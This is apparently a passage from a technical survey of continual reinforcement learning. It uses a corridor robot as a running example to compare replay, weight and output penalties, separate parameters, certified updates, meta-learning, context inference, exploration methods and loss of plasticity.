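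Kessler and colleagues called their best combination Continual-Dreamer. On Minigrid and Minihack, two collections of grid-based games, it outperformed earlier methods that needed no task labels. Their tasks include opening doors with keys, avoiding lava and crossing a river. The main competitor, CLEAR, also replays old experience but has no world model. However, a policy can forget old tasks even when the world model retains them. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) addresses this problem by rehearsing old tasks in generated experience.

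Replay's main drawback is the storage it needs. A small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels takes about 12 kilobytes, so a robot that records 20 images a second for eight hours produces about 7 gigabytes a day.

### When old data mislead

The Continual-Dreamer experiments assumed that no two tasks share a state, so records from different tasks could not contradict each other. The corridor robot's records can contradict each other, because the same position and motor setting lead to different results on different floors.

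Suppose the robot must choose its route at a junction from which it can't see the corridor floor. If 80% of the training data come from tiles, the robot's estimate for the corridor is

0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−40) = −24.

That is better than the side passage's −30, so the robot keeps choosing the corridor even though thick carpet now covers it. With 60% of the data from carpet, the estimate falls to −32 and the robot switches to the passage, which is right for carpet but wrong for tiles. The mixture determines on which floor the robot takes the wrong route, and no mixture gives the right route on both.

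A world model has the same problem. If it can't distinguish the floors and 80% of its data come from tiles, it predicts an advance of 0.45 metres per second, when the true figures are 0.5 on tiles and 0.25 on carpet. Kessler and colleagues cite earlier work in which old experience also interfered with learning when only the rewards had changed.

If the old floor will never return, engineers can delete the records that no longer hold. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 proposal by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues for a buffer with "local forgetting", which replaces old records close to the new ones and keeps the rest. The robot would lose its old data about the carpeted corridor but keep its data about the lift lobby. If the old floor may return, it is better to label each record with its context and give the label to the policy and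 the world model.

Engineers are sometimes not allowed to keep the data, for example because the images show people. *Knowledge Retention in Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fu et al., 2025) proposes DRAGO, which trains on synthetic experience instead of stored records. Synthetic data can still be out of date, and it inherits the errors of the model that generates it.

### Penalties on weights

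A penalty keeps the policy near its old version without replaying old trips. For the one-weight example, engineers can add λ(w − 1)² to the new loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

(w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)².

The minimum is at w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

| λ | w | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

A stronger penalty on weight changes only shifts the drop in performance from the earlier context to the new one. A larger network has more capacity to handle both contexts if the penalty leaves the right weights free to change.

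Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, tries to identify those weights. Its loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value after training in the old context, and Fᵢ its importance there. For a policy, engineers can estimate the importance as

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(a | o) / ∂θᵢ)²],

averaged over old observations and the actions that the old policy chooses. If a small change in a weight strongly affects the probabilities of those actions, its importance is high.

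In the two-weight network, v does not affect the output on tiles, so EWC gives it zero importance. EWC holds u at 1 and lets v move to −2 without penalty, which gives zero loss on both floors. Penalising both weights equally, with (u − 1)² + v², leaves a loss of 0.44 on each floor.

EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the importance. For a network of 33 million weights, the size of the NetHack agent, these take about 264 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Engineers can delete the old data after computing the importances. But EWC needs a signal when a context ends so that it can record the weights then. Kessler and colleagues note that the original version, which learned several Atari games with limited forgetting, needed this signal at each change.

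The penalty is also a soft constraint, so a large enough new loss can outweigh it. If the new loss in the one-weight example is ten times as large and λ stays at 3, training ends at w = −0.54 and the old loss rises from 0.25 to 2.37. A value of λ that protected the policy during one change may therefore not protect it during the next.

### Penalties on outputs

Engineers usually care about what the policy does, whatever its weights are. They can penalise changes in its choices directly with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty:

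L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β E[KL(π_old(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o))],

where the average runs over observations o from the old context and β is the strength of the penalty. During training, the system passes stored observations through the old and the new policy and compares their action probabilities.

For small changes, the divergence is approximately ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ Fᵢⱼ ΔθᵢΔθⱼ, where Δθᵢ is the change in weight i and Fᵢⱼ extends EWC's importance to pairs of weights. EWC keeps only the terms where i = j, so it approximates an output penalty without needing stored observations. Luo and colleagues' method similarly replaces a limit on divergence from earlier behaviour with a penalty on weight movement, and it stores no old data.

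The approximation can fail badly when the old policy was almost certain of its choice. Suppose the robot turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a single weight. The importance of z is then p(1 − p). The table compares the penalties, with λ = β = 1, for an update that changes p to 1/2.

| Old probability of turning left | EWC penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.082 |
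| 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.69 |

EWC measures importance only at the old weights, where a tiny change in z hardly alters a near-certain choice, so it assigns z little importance. The KL penalty compares the old and new policies' action probabilities, so it increases when a well-learned habit is lost. This may be one reason why an output penalty did much better than EWC in the NetHack experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, though other differences between the methods could also explain it.

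The output penalty requires a copy of the old policy and enough old observations to cover the behaviour worth keeping. If the stored images contain no people, the penalty does not directly preserve how the robot drives around people. Luo and colleagues found that penalising divergence on new observations is no substitute for using old ones.

An output penalty also preserves behaviour that is no longer right. Suppose the old policy chose the side passage on 10% of trips, and thick carpet now makes the passage ten points better than the corridor. Suppose also that the junction looks the same as before and training maximises the expected return minus β times the divergence. The new policy then chooses the passage on 91% of trips with β = 1 but on only 32% with β = 10. With β = 10, the robot loses about 6.8 points per trip compared with always taking the passage. If the carpet is permanent, that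 loss continues until someone weakens the penalty.

### Separate parameters

The simplest way to give each context separate weights is to save a full copy of the policy for each one, as Alegre and colleagues' MBCD does in its library. Training the robot on carpet then can't alter its policy for tiles. But storage grows with the number of contexts, and separately trained copies don't share later improvements. If the robot learns on carpet to keep away from a new staircase, it has to learn the same thing again for tiles.

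Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed CKA-RL to reuse earlier learning and limit the storage. It describes each task by a "knowledge vector", which is a list of adjustments to the weights of a shared base policy. For task k, the weights are

θₖ = θ_base + Σ αⱼvⱼ + vₖ, with j running from 1 to k − 1,

where vⱼ is the vector from an earlier task and vₖ the new one. The mixing factors αⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The method works as follows:

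1. The agent trains normally on the first task. The resulting weights become θ_base and stay fixed. The pool of vectors starts with v₁ = 0, so the agent can ignore its earlier adjustments by putting nearly all the weight on this vector.
2. For each new task, it sets vₖ to zero and trains only vₖ and the mixing factors.
3. It adds the finished vₖ to the pool.
4. If the pool exceeds its limit, it finds the two vectors that point in the most similar directions and replaces them with their average.

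Hu, Lian and colleagues tested this on a sequence of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and on variants of two Atari games, Freeway and SpaceInvaders. The agents trained for a million steps per task. The table gives averages over the three sequences. Forward transfer measures how much an agent's earlier training speeds up its learning of a new task, where 0 means no benefit over starting from scratch and 1 means immediate perfect performance.

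| Method | Average success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a single policy | 0.208 | 0.389 |
| Fine-tuning, with a copy saved after each task | 0.703 | 0.389 |
| CompoNet, a growing modular network | 0.720 | 0.467 |
| CKA-RL | 0.750 | 0.505 |

CKA-RL's success rate was 4.2% higher than CompoNet's in relative terms, and its forward transfer was 8.0% higher. Saving copies of a single fine-tuned policy gives most of CKA-RL's advantage over that policy, raising success from 0.208 to 0.703 without changing the training. CKA-RL added another 0.047, which is much smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.3, although these probably include differences between easy and hard tasks as well as between runs.

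The saved copies help only if the agent can select the right one. When Hu, Lian and colleagues tested the final CKA-RL policy alone on all the tasks, it averaged 0.397, barely above the 0.393 of the next best method. This test was apparently scored differently from the main comparison, because the last fine-tuned policy scored 0.373 here and 0.208 there. Even so, the final policy clearly had not retained all the earlier tasks. On Freeway, CKA-RL's forgetting was 0.45. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, had a forgetting of only 0.04, but this is less impressive because it also learned much less, with an average success of 0.277 against CKA-RL's 0.792.

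Merging limits the pool to five vectors for the Atari games and eight for the robot arm, so its memory use stops growing. It also improved success on Freeway slightly, from 0.782 to 0.792. But averaging two vectors discards their differences. Suppose one vector is (1, 0.2) and another is (1, −0.2), where the second number steers the robot slightly right or left to compensate for a worn motor. They point in similar directions, but their average, (1, 0), contains no steering correction. To restore an old policy exactly, engineers would also have to save its full weights, which takes more storage with every task. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* offers another compromise, in which the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

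With separate parameters for each context, preserving earlier behaviour also depends on the detector, which has to identify the context before the robot can choose the right policy.

### Certified updates

Replay and penalties make forgetting less likely but do not rule it out. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for a region around the old weights in which every network meets a chosen requirement. Any training method can then update the network, as long as the new weights stay in that region.

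In the one-weight example, the method might require the old loss to be at most 0.25, which holds for every w from 0.5 to 1.5. Training pushes w towards −1, but the method returns it to 0.5 whenever it leaves this range. The λ = 3 penalty also gives w = 0.5, but that result depends on the size of the new loss. With the requirement, w still stops at 0.5 if the new loss is ten times as large.

Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable for a real network, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for simple shapes, such as a box that gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. With several old tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of all the tasks' regions, which can only shrink as tasks are added.

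Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, bring this approach to reinforcement learning with a method called CertAlign. It restricts later training to weights for which the policy provably retains its behaviour in the original task. The same three researchers describe a closely related method in detail in *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), where the behaviour to preserve is the avoidance of unsafe actions:

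1. Engineers specify which actions are unsafe in which states. A program lists every state that has an unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
2. The method looks for the largest box around the old weights in which the safe actions keep a high enough total probability in every listed state.
3. After each training update, it moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest limit.

If M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state, "high enough" means more than M/(1 + M). With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most probable action must be safe.

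SafeAdapt checks a whole box at once by computing the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network can produce. Suppose a safe action scores 2 and an unsafe one scores 1 with the old weights, and no change within the box can move either score by more than 0.3. The safe action then scores at least 1.7 and the unsafe one at most 1.3, so the safe action scores higher for every network in the box.

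In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes move when the task changes. The agent received a label for the current task. The table shows average results over ten runs on a 4 × 4 grid, after training on the new task.

| Training on the new task | Dangerous states handled safely, old task | Trips without a fall, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
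|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

EWC handled 94% of the dangerous states safely, but a single mistake on the agent's usual route is enough to make every trip fail. SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on an 8 × 8 grid too, but its reward on the new task fell to 0.88, while the other methods still scored 1.00.

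SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the stated requirement. In another grid game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the agent's reward on the old task dropped from 1.96 to 0.91 with SafeAdapt, the same as with unrestricted training. The agent still avoided the poisoned apples but had forgotten how to collect many of the good ones.

CertAlign's stated aim is to preserve behaviour more generally. The paper reports that, in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, it was the only method tested that preserved the original behaviour both provably and in practice. It describes the method's remaining ability to learn new tasks as "non-trivial", which suggests that the restriction reduced that ability.

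Neither method is ready for a robot with a camera. SafeAdapt's proof requires a complete list of dangerous states. Such a list is easy to make for a grid with 64 squares, but there are too many possible colour images to list, even at small sizes. Lunar Lander has continuous positions and speeds, so a finite list can't cover all its states either. Engineers could certify a sample of states instead, but the guarantees that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive for samples hold only with a certain probability and for states drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

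Larger networks add another difficulty. The method calculates the range of outputs by assuming the worst case at every layer, but those worst cases may not be able to occur together. As the calculated range widens, the box that the method can certify shrinks, leaving less room for learning. Anisimov and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units and acknowledge that certification may become too conservative for larger ones.

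SafeAdapt's proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, so it doesn't cover random exploration. The certificate applies to the old task, so an agent can still fall into a new hole while learning where the holes are.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on whether old contexts will return, whether engineers may keep old data, and whether the old behaviour is still right. If the old context will not return, plain fine-tuning is enough, and a saved copy of the old policy is an easy safeguard in case that judgement is wrong. The comparison below covers cases where the context may return.

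| Method | Old data to keep | Old behaviour it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past experience, or a model that can generate it | Still right, or different in ways the policy can recognise from its input |
| EWC | None after computing the importances | Still right, with enough spare weights for new learning |
| KL penalty | Observations that cover the behaviour | Still right for those observations |
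| Separate parameters | None, but one set of weights per context | Right only in its own context |
| Certified updates | None after computing the region | A precise requirement that must always hold |

The corridor robot's old driving behaviour is still correct in dim light, and bright images will return in the morning, so replaying some stored bright images is a sensible default. If privacy rules forbid storing images, EWC is an easier replacement than a KL penalty, which also needs observations. For the worn motor, the policy needs separate parameters or an input that indicates the motor's condition.

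Engineers can also combine the methods. The robot could have separate route policies for tiles and thick carpet, and use replay in each to preserve rarely used skills such as passing a group of people. A rule against driving onto the stairs should apply on every type of floor. Until certification works for camera images, a separate safety system that blocks the wheels near the stairs is a more practical way to enforce this rule.

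## Fast adaptation against stable learning

Whatever method a system uses to protect its old behaviour, it also needs a learning speed for new behaviour. Faster learning corrects outdated estimates sooner after a real change, but it also makes them follow chance fluctuations that slower learning would average out.

### The trade-off in a single estimate

Suppose the corridor robot keeps an estimate m of the average return from the corridor. After each trip with return y, it moves the estimate by a fraction η of the error:

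m ← m + η(y − m).

This is also one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(y − m)², with η as the learning rate.

If the true average jumps, a share (1 − η)ⁿ of the gap remains after n steps. To find the noise in the estimate, let σ² be the variance of a single return and v the variance of m. Each step multiplies v by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ². In the long run v stops changing, so v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ², which gives v = σ²η/(2 − η).

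With η = 0.5, the robot corrects 90% of a jump in 4 steps, but its estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation 0.58 times that of a single return. With η = 0.05, the correction takes 45 steps and the fluctuation falls to 0.16 times the standard deviation of a single return.

If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate with η = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 5.8. On tiles, the corridor averages −20 and the side passage −30, so the robot wrongly changes route if its estimate for the corridor drops below −30. With Gaussian returns, the estimate is that low about 4% of the time. The mistake can last, because a robot that has stopped using the corridor gets no new returns from it. With η = 0.05, the robot almost never makes this mistake, but it adapts more slowly when thick carpet lowers the corridor's average to −40. The estimate then takes 14 trips to drop below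 −30, compared with two for η = 0.5, so the dynamic regret is 140 points instead of 20.

No fixed η suits rare, abrupt changes, because the best value is large just after a change and small the rest of the time. Restarting after an alarm has roughly this effect but depends on a detector.

### Sliding windows and discounting

A sliding window averages only the last w observations. Discounting gives an observation from k steps ago a weight proportional to γᵏ, where γ discounts the past instead of future rewards. With γ = 1 − η, discounting and the step-size rule give the same estimate in the long run. The table compares windows and step sizes that produce equally noisy estimates.

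| Rule | Noise, as a share of σ | Steps to correct half of a jump | Steps to correct nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 | 4 |
| Window of 3 | 0.58 | 2 | 3 |
| η = 0.05 | 0.16 | 14 | 45 |
| Window of 39 | 0.16 | 20 | 36 |

Neither method has a detector, so neither raises false alarms or needs a threshold. But both constantly discard old data, even when the data are still correct. After 1,000 trips over unchanged tiles, the average of all the returns has a noise of 0.03σ, while the average over a window of 39 trips stays at 0.16σ no matter how many trips follow. A replay buffer that drops its oldest episodes first is also a sliding window.

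The best window depends on how fast the environment changes. Suppose the tread on the robot's wheels wears down and its average return drifts by δ points per trip. The average of the last w trips lags behind by about δw/2 and has a noise of σ/√w. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest at

w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

With σ = 10 and a drift of 0.1 points per trip, the best window is 27 trips, and with a tenth of that drift it is 126. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a regret bound with the same structure for much more general problems. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√w, and other parts grow with the amount of change inside the window. If the environment changes slowly enough, it is best to keep all the data.

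Choosing w this way requires knowing the rate of change in advance. *Hedging the Drift* (2019) removes this requirement for bandits with a "bandit-over-bandit" method, in which a second learning algorithm chooses the window length for the first.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) combines windows and discounting with UCB, a rule that chooses the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In this combination, windows and discounting also help an agent find improvements. As the robot's old data about the corridor expire, the bonus for the corridor grows until the robot tries it again. The robot would eventually find out that workmen have removed the carpet, which a passive detector can't do while the robot stays in the passage.

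The paper also proves that some such effort is necessary. In a stationary bandit problem, the best algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. Any algorithm that achieves this must have regret of at least order T/log T when the environment has change-points, because it tries inferior actions so rarely that one of them can become the best long before the algorithm detects the change. For T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, T/log T is about 1,090, compared with 100 for √T.

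*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that in problems with several states, a window can mix data from different contexts into a model of an environment that never existed. For example, suppose a room has two doors and a single lock that moves between them, so one door is always open. If a robot tries the left door while it is locked and the right door after the lock has moved there, its window records both doors as locked, and the room is almost unreachable in the resulting model. The paper proves that the longest travel time between two states in such a model can grow in proportion to the length of the window, even if every real version of the environment is easy to cross.

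### Meta-learning

Meta-learning eases the trade-off by preparing a network before release so that a few gradient steps on a little data are enough to adapt it. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a world model. Their method, GrBAL, repeats the following cycle at every time step:

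1. It starts from the prepared weights θ and takes one gradient step that reduces the model's prediction error over the last 16 or 32 time steps.
2. A planner uses the adapted model to predict the results of many possible action sequences and chooses the next action.
3. The robot acts, and GrBAL discards the adapted weights and returns to θ.

Meta-training looks for the θ that makes this single step as useful as possible. It takes short segments of recorded experience, adapts the model on the first part of each, and measures the prediction error on the part that follows:

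minimise over θ: E[L_future(θ − α∇L_past(θ))],

where L is the prediction error and α the learning rate of the gradient step. Ordinary training would minimise the error of θ itself.

A small model shows how the starting weights can make such a difference. Suppose the model predicts the robot's speed as p = b + s·w, with w = 0 at the start and a learning rate of 0.01. If the measured speed is v, one gradient step on ½(v − p)² changes b by 0.01(v − p) and w by 0.01s(v − p), while s doesn't change because w is zero. The prediction therefore moves by 0.01(1 + s²)(v − p). Two models with the same b but different s start with the same prediction, yet the step corrects 2% of the error when s = 1 and about all of it when s = 10.

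Meta-training can make a network sensitive in this way to the quantities that varied during training, such as grip, and insensitive to the rest. Sixteen readings can determine a few such quantities reasonably well, though not a million weights. The trade-off remains even for these quantities, since averaging 16 independent readings still leaves a quarter of the noise of a single reading.

Returning to θ after every action also keeps the model stable. An odd reading can affect the model only while it is among the last 16 or 32, and repeated updates can't overwrite what the model learned before release. But the reset also means that GrBAL can learn about a new floor only from its most recent readings, however long the robot drives on it.

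Nagabandi and colleagues trained GrBAL on the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of real experience per task, while the methods without a world model used about two days' worth. In simulation, they disabled a joint or a leg, sometimes mid-run, and sometimes choosing one that had never been disabled in training. GrBAL did better than both a model that never adapted and an ordinary model that took the same kind of gradient steps without meta-training. The ordinary model did worse than the one that never adapted where conditions changed quickly, so the benefit came from GrBAL's meta-trained starting weights rather than from updating alone.

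GrBAL was also tested on a small six-legged robot, with about 30 minutes of training data from each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot didn't need to adapt on these familiar surfaces. In 12 comparisons, covering four paths on each surface, GrBAL followed the path more accurately in five, the fixed model did in six, and they tied in one. Unnecessary adaptation therefore did little harm to accuracy here, though it may do more with fine-tuning, which keeps its changes. GrBAL was clearly more accurate than both alternatives when the robot had a missing leg, a slope to walk on or a load to pull, none of which were in the training data.

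The method is still in use as a standard of comparison, for example in *MetaKoopman* (2026), a study of models for changing dynamics.

### Context inference

The fixed network described earlier, which takes recent experience as input, can also ease the trade-off by identifying the present conditions. Suppose the robot knows that its floor is either tiles, where it moves at 0.5 metres per second, or thick carpet, where it moves at 0.25. If each speed reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.05. The robot can conclude that it is on tiles if the average is above 0.375 and on carpet otherwise, and it will be wrong about 0.6% of the time. Because it knows in advance which floors exist, it can take its speed to be exactly 0.5 or 0.25 after only four readings, without the noise that a moving average would keep.

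Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this approach for a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. They trained it entirely in simulation, in two phases:

1. The simulator varies friction, load, motor strength and other conditions, 17 numbers in all. An encoder compresses these into 8 numbers, and the walking policy learns by reinforcement learning with the 8 numbers as an extra input.
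2. A real robot can't read the simulator's settings, so a second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. The robot walks with the module's own estimates while collecting the training data, so the data include the stumbles that follow from poor estimates.

All the weights stay fixed after release. The module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second. The method works because a slippery floor or a heavy load changes how the legs respond to a command.

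Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in simulation with conditions that changed at random about once a second.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained to cope with all conditions, without identifying them | 62.4% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |

RMA achieved about 80% of the improvement over the robust policy that perfect knowledge of the conditions would bring. Another method used 40,000 steps of experience to search for the best 8 numbers by trial and error. It succeeded only 41.7% of the time because the conditions changed faster than it could adapt.

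The robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, succeeded in 90% of its runs on a real sheet of oiled plastic. In one run that Kumar and colleagues analysed, the module's estimate changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the floor was slippery. Because this kind of network is fixed, it cannot forget, and a wrong estimate can cause a fall but does not permanently change the policy.

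### Outside the training range

If the robot moves at 0.1 metres per second on a new floor, a network trained only on tiles and thick carpet will misidentify the floor as thick carpet, and its predictions will be wrong by a factor of 2.5. Trained networks can interpolate between their training conditions, and some generalise well beyond them, but neither is guaranteed.

Nagabandi and colleagues tested adaptation on a simulated arm that external forces pushed off course. They trained several models on equal amounts of data but different ranges of force. The model trained on the widest range did best, and the one trained without external forces did worst. Three models trained on intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a force larger than any in their training data. Some variety in training was therefore enough for adaptation to work slightly beyond the training range.

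RMA trained with simulated loads of up to 6 kg, but the real robot carried 12 kg with a high success rate. It also managed the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training contained no stairs. It still fell after sudden drops and when several legs were blocked at once. *LocoFormer* (2025) uses a much longer record of experience and trains on a wide variety of simulated robot bodies. Its robot learned to walk on stilts after seven or eight seconds. When researchers cut off its lower legs, it learned to walk on its knees in tens of seconds. Its training had included neither situation. These demonstrations don't establish how often such recoveries succeed. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a robot adapted within half a second to a locked leg and a 5 kg load, but the experiments covered only joint and weight changes on one type of robot.

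Engineers can widen the training range, but this has a drawback. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg, tested with a 15 kg load and on a slippery floor. Both conditions lay outside a narrow training range and inside a wide one. The table shows success rates in simulation.

| Policy | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
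| Narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range, with RMA | 70% | 95% |
| Retrained in a simulator with estimated load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained in an adapted world model | 97% | 99% |

The policy with the wide range learned to crouch and walk on its knees, which kept it stable in every condition but counted as a failure. RMA avoided this, but its results with the load varied greatly between training runs, and it used more power than the retrained policies. The zero in the fourth row came from a wrong friction estimate. The method estimated the coefficient at 0.89 when it was 0.25, and a policy trained for the wrong floor did worse than one with no estimate.

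Dai and colleagues' method, in the last row, collects about 30 minutes of data in the new conditions, fine-tunes a world model on it, and then retrains the policy inside that model. The data came from 20 policies because variety mattered. In one test, a world model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately. On the real robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oiled ground, while the original policy failed every time. These tests covered only the new conditions, so they don't show whether the retrained policy could still walk well without the load.

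A robot could use inference, which takes half a second, to stay upright when conditions change. It could retrain, which takes half an hour of data collection, only if the new condition lasts and its performance remains poor.

### Which exploration methods recover fastest

Adaptation also depends on the data the agent collects after the change. Balloch compared the plain PPO algorithm with ten variants that each add some form of exploration. NoisyNets adds random noise to the policy's weights. RE3 rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of states. DIAYN gives the policy a random code and trains it to behave differently for each code. ICM rewards the agent for reaching outcomes it predicted badly, but only counts outcomes its actions can influence.

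Balloch used two main measures. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps after the change until the agent reaches 95% of its maximum performance in the new task, so lower is better. The transfer area under the curve, or Tr-AUC, is

½ × (final return before the change + average return during adaptation).

An agent that scored 0.96 before the change and averaged 0.60 while adapting has a Tr-AUC of 0.78. Including the earlier score penalises a method that seems to adapt well only because it had learned little beforehand.

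The tasks included three grid worlds, in which the door began to require a different key, harmless lava became deadly, or safe walls turned into deadly lava. In a fourth task, the thigh of a simulated walker doubled in length to 0.3 metres. The table gives the adaptive efficiency of some methods in millions of steps.

| Method | Different key | Lava becomes deadly | Walls become lava | Longer thigh |
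|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| DIAYN | 1.52 | 3.65 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 | 0.77 | 4.18 |

The fastest method in each task used randomness or variety. NoisyNets recovered fastest with the new key, RE3 in both lava tasks, and DIAYN with the walker's longer thigh. Only NoisyNets beat plain PPO in all four tasks. Balloch suggests that ICM did badly because it ignores changes the agent did not cause, which may include the change it needs to learn about. For the walker, the new best actions were close to the old ones, so a little noise was enough to find them.

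These averages leave out runs that never recovered, which can make a method look better than it is. When the lava became deadly, RE3 had the best adaptive efficiency, but its Tr-AUC was 0.68, below plain PPO's 0.74. Tr-AUC counts every run that had learned the original task, so some of RE3's runs probably recovered slowly or not at all. NoisyNets had the best Tr-AUC in this task, at 0.84. In LavaProof, where the lava became safe, adaptive efficiency is uninformative because the old route still earned nearly the maximum reward.

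Balloch also concludes that methods based on randomness and variety learn the original task more slowly, which would be another form of the trade-off between speed and stability. The figures in *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), a paper on the same experiments, are less clear, because one of these methods, NoisyNets, learned the original task faster than plain PPO in four of the five tasks.

### Loss of plasticity

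A network trained for long enough can lose its ability to adapt, whatever data it receives. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on a large scale in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

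To separate this from forgetting, they trained another network on a growing set of image classes and kept all the old classes in the training data. Once all 100 classes had been added, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same data.

They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The agent did well until the first change and then did worse after each one. Performance also collapsed when friction was constant. It improved for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Even with constant friction, the network's training data shifts because the agent's own behaviour keeps changing.

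Inside the networks, Dohare and colleagues measured three trends that accompanied the loss:

- Many units became dormant. A common type of unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z is negative for every input, the output and its gradient are both zero, and training can't change the unit's weights.
- The remaining units became more alike. The measure for this is the stable rank, the number of independent patterns needed to account for 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs.
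- The weights grew. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units during ordinary training. It tracks the usefulness u of each unit by

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|,

where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A dormant unit has h = 0, so its u falls towards zero. At intervals, the method gives the unit with the lowest u new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's output at first, and the method leaves it alone for a set number of updates so that it has time to become useful. In one network with 512 units in its last layer, this replaced about one unit of that layer every 200 updates.

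With this method and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction and lost little or no plasticity when friction changed. The penalty alone also helped, but it kept the weights so small that the ant couldn't settle on good behaviour.

Replacing little-used units could cause forgetting, which these experiments were not designed to measure. Suppose one unit responds only to people in the corridor. After 500 updates without people in the data, its usefulness score has fallen by more than 99%, so the method may replace it even though the robot still needs it. Replaying old experience with people in it would keep the score up.

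### Work since 2025

Researchers still disagree about why plasticity declines. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown, so it judges plasticity by performance. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to derive two causal mechanisms mathematically and proposes a remedy, tested on three collections of tasks.

A PPO policy for continuous actions usually samples each action from a bell curve, whose width determines how much the policy explores. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that this width had a significant effect on how much plasticity the network lost. So an exploration method such as NoisyNets may affect later learning through both the data it collects and how much plasticity the network keeps. Balloch's experiments did not separate these two effects.

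*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) tested SAC, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. One such method is a reset, which gives part or all of a network new random weights. Adding layer normalization, which keeps the signals within a layer on a common scale, made resets less effective at every level of observation noise, so methods that help individually may not combine well. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could slow it in easier ones.

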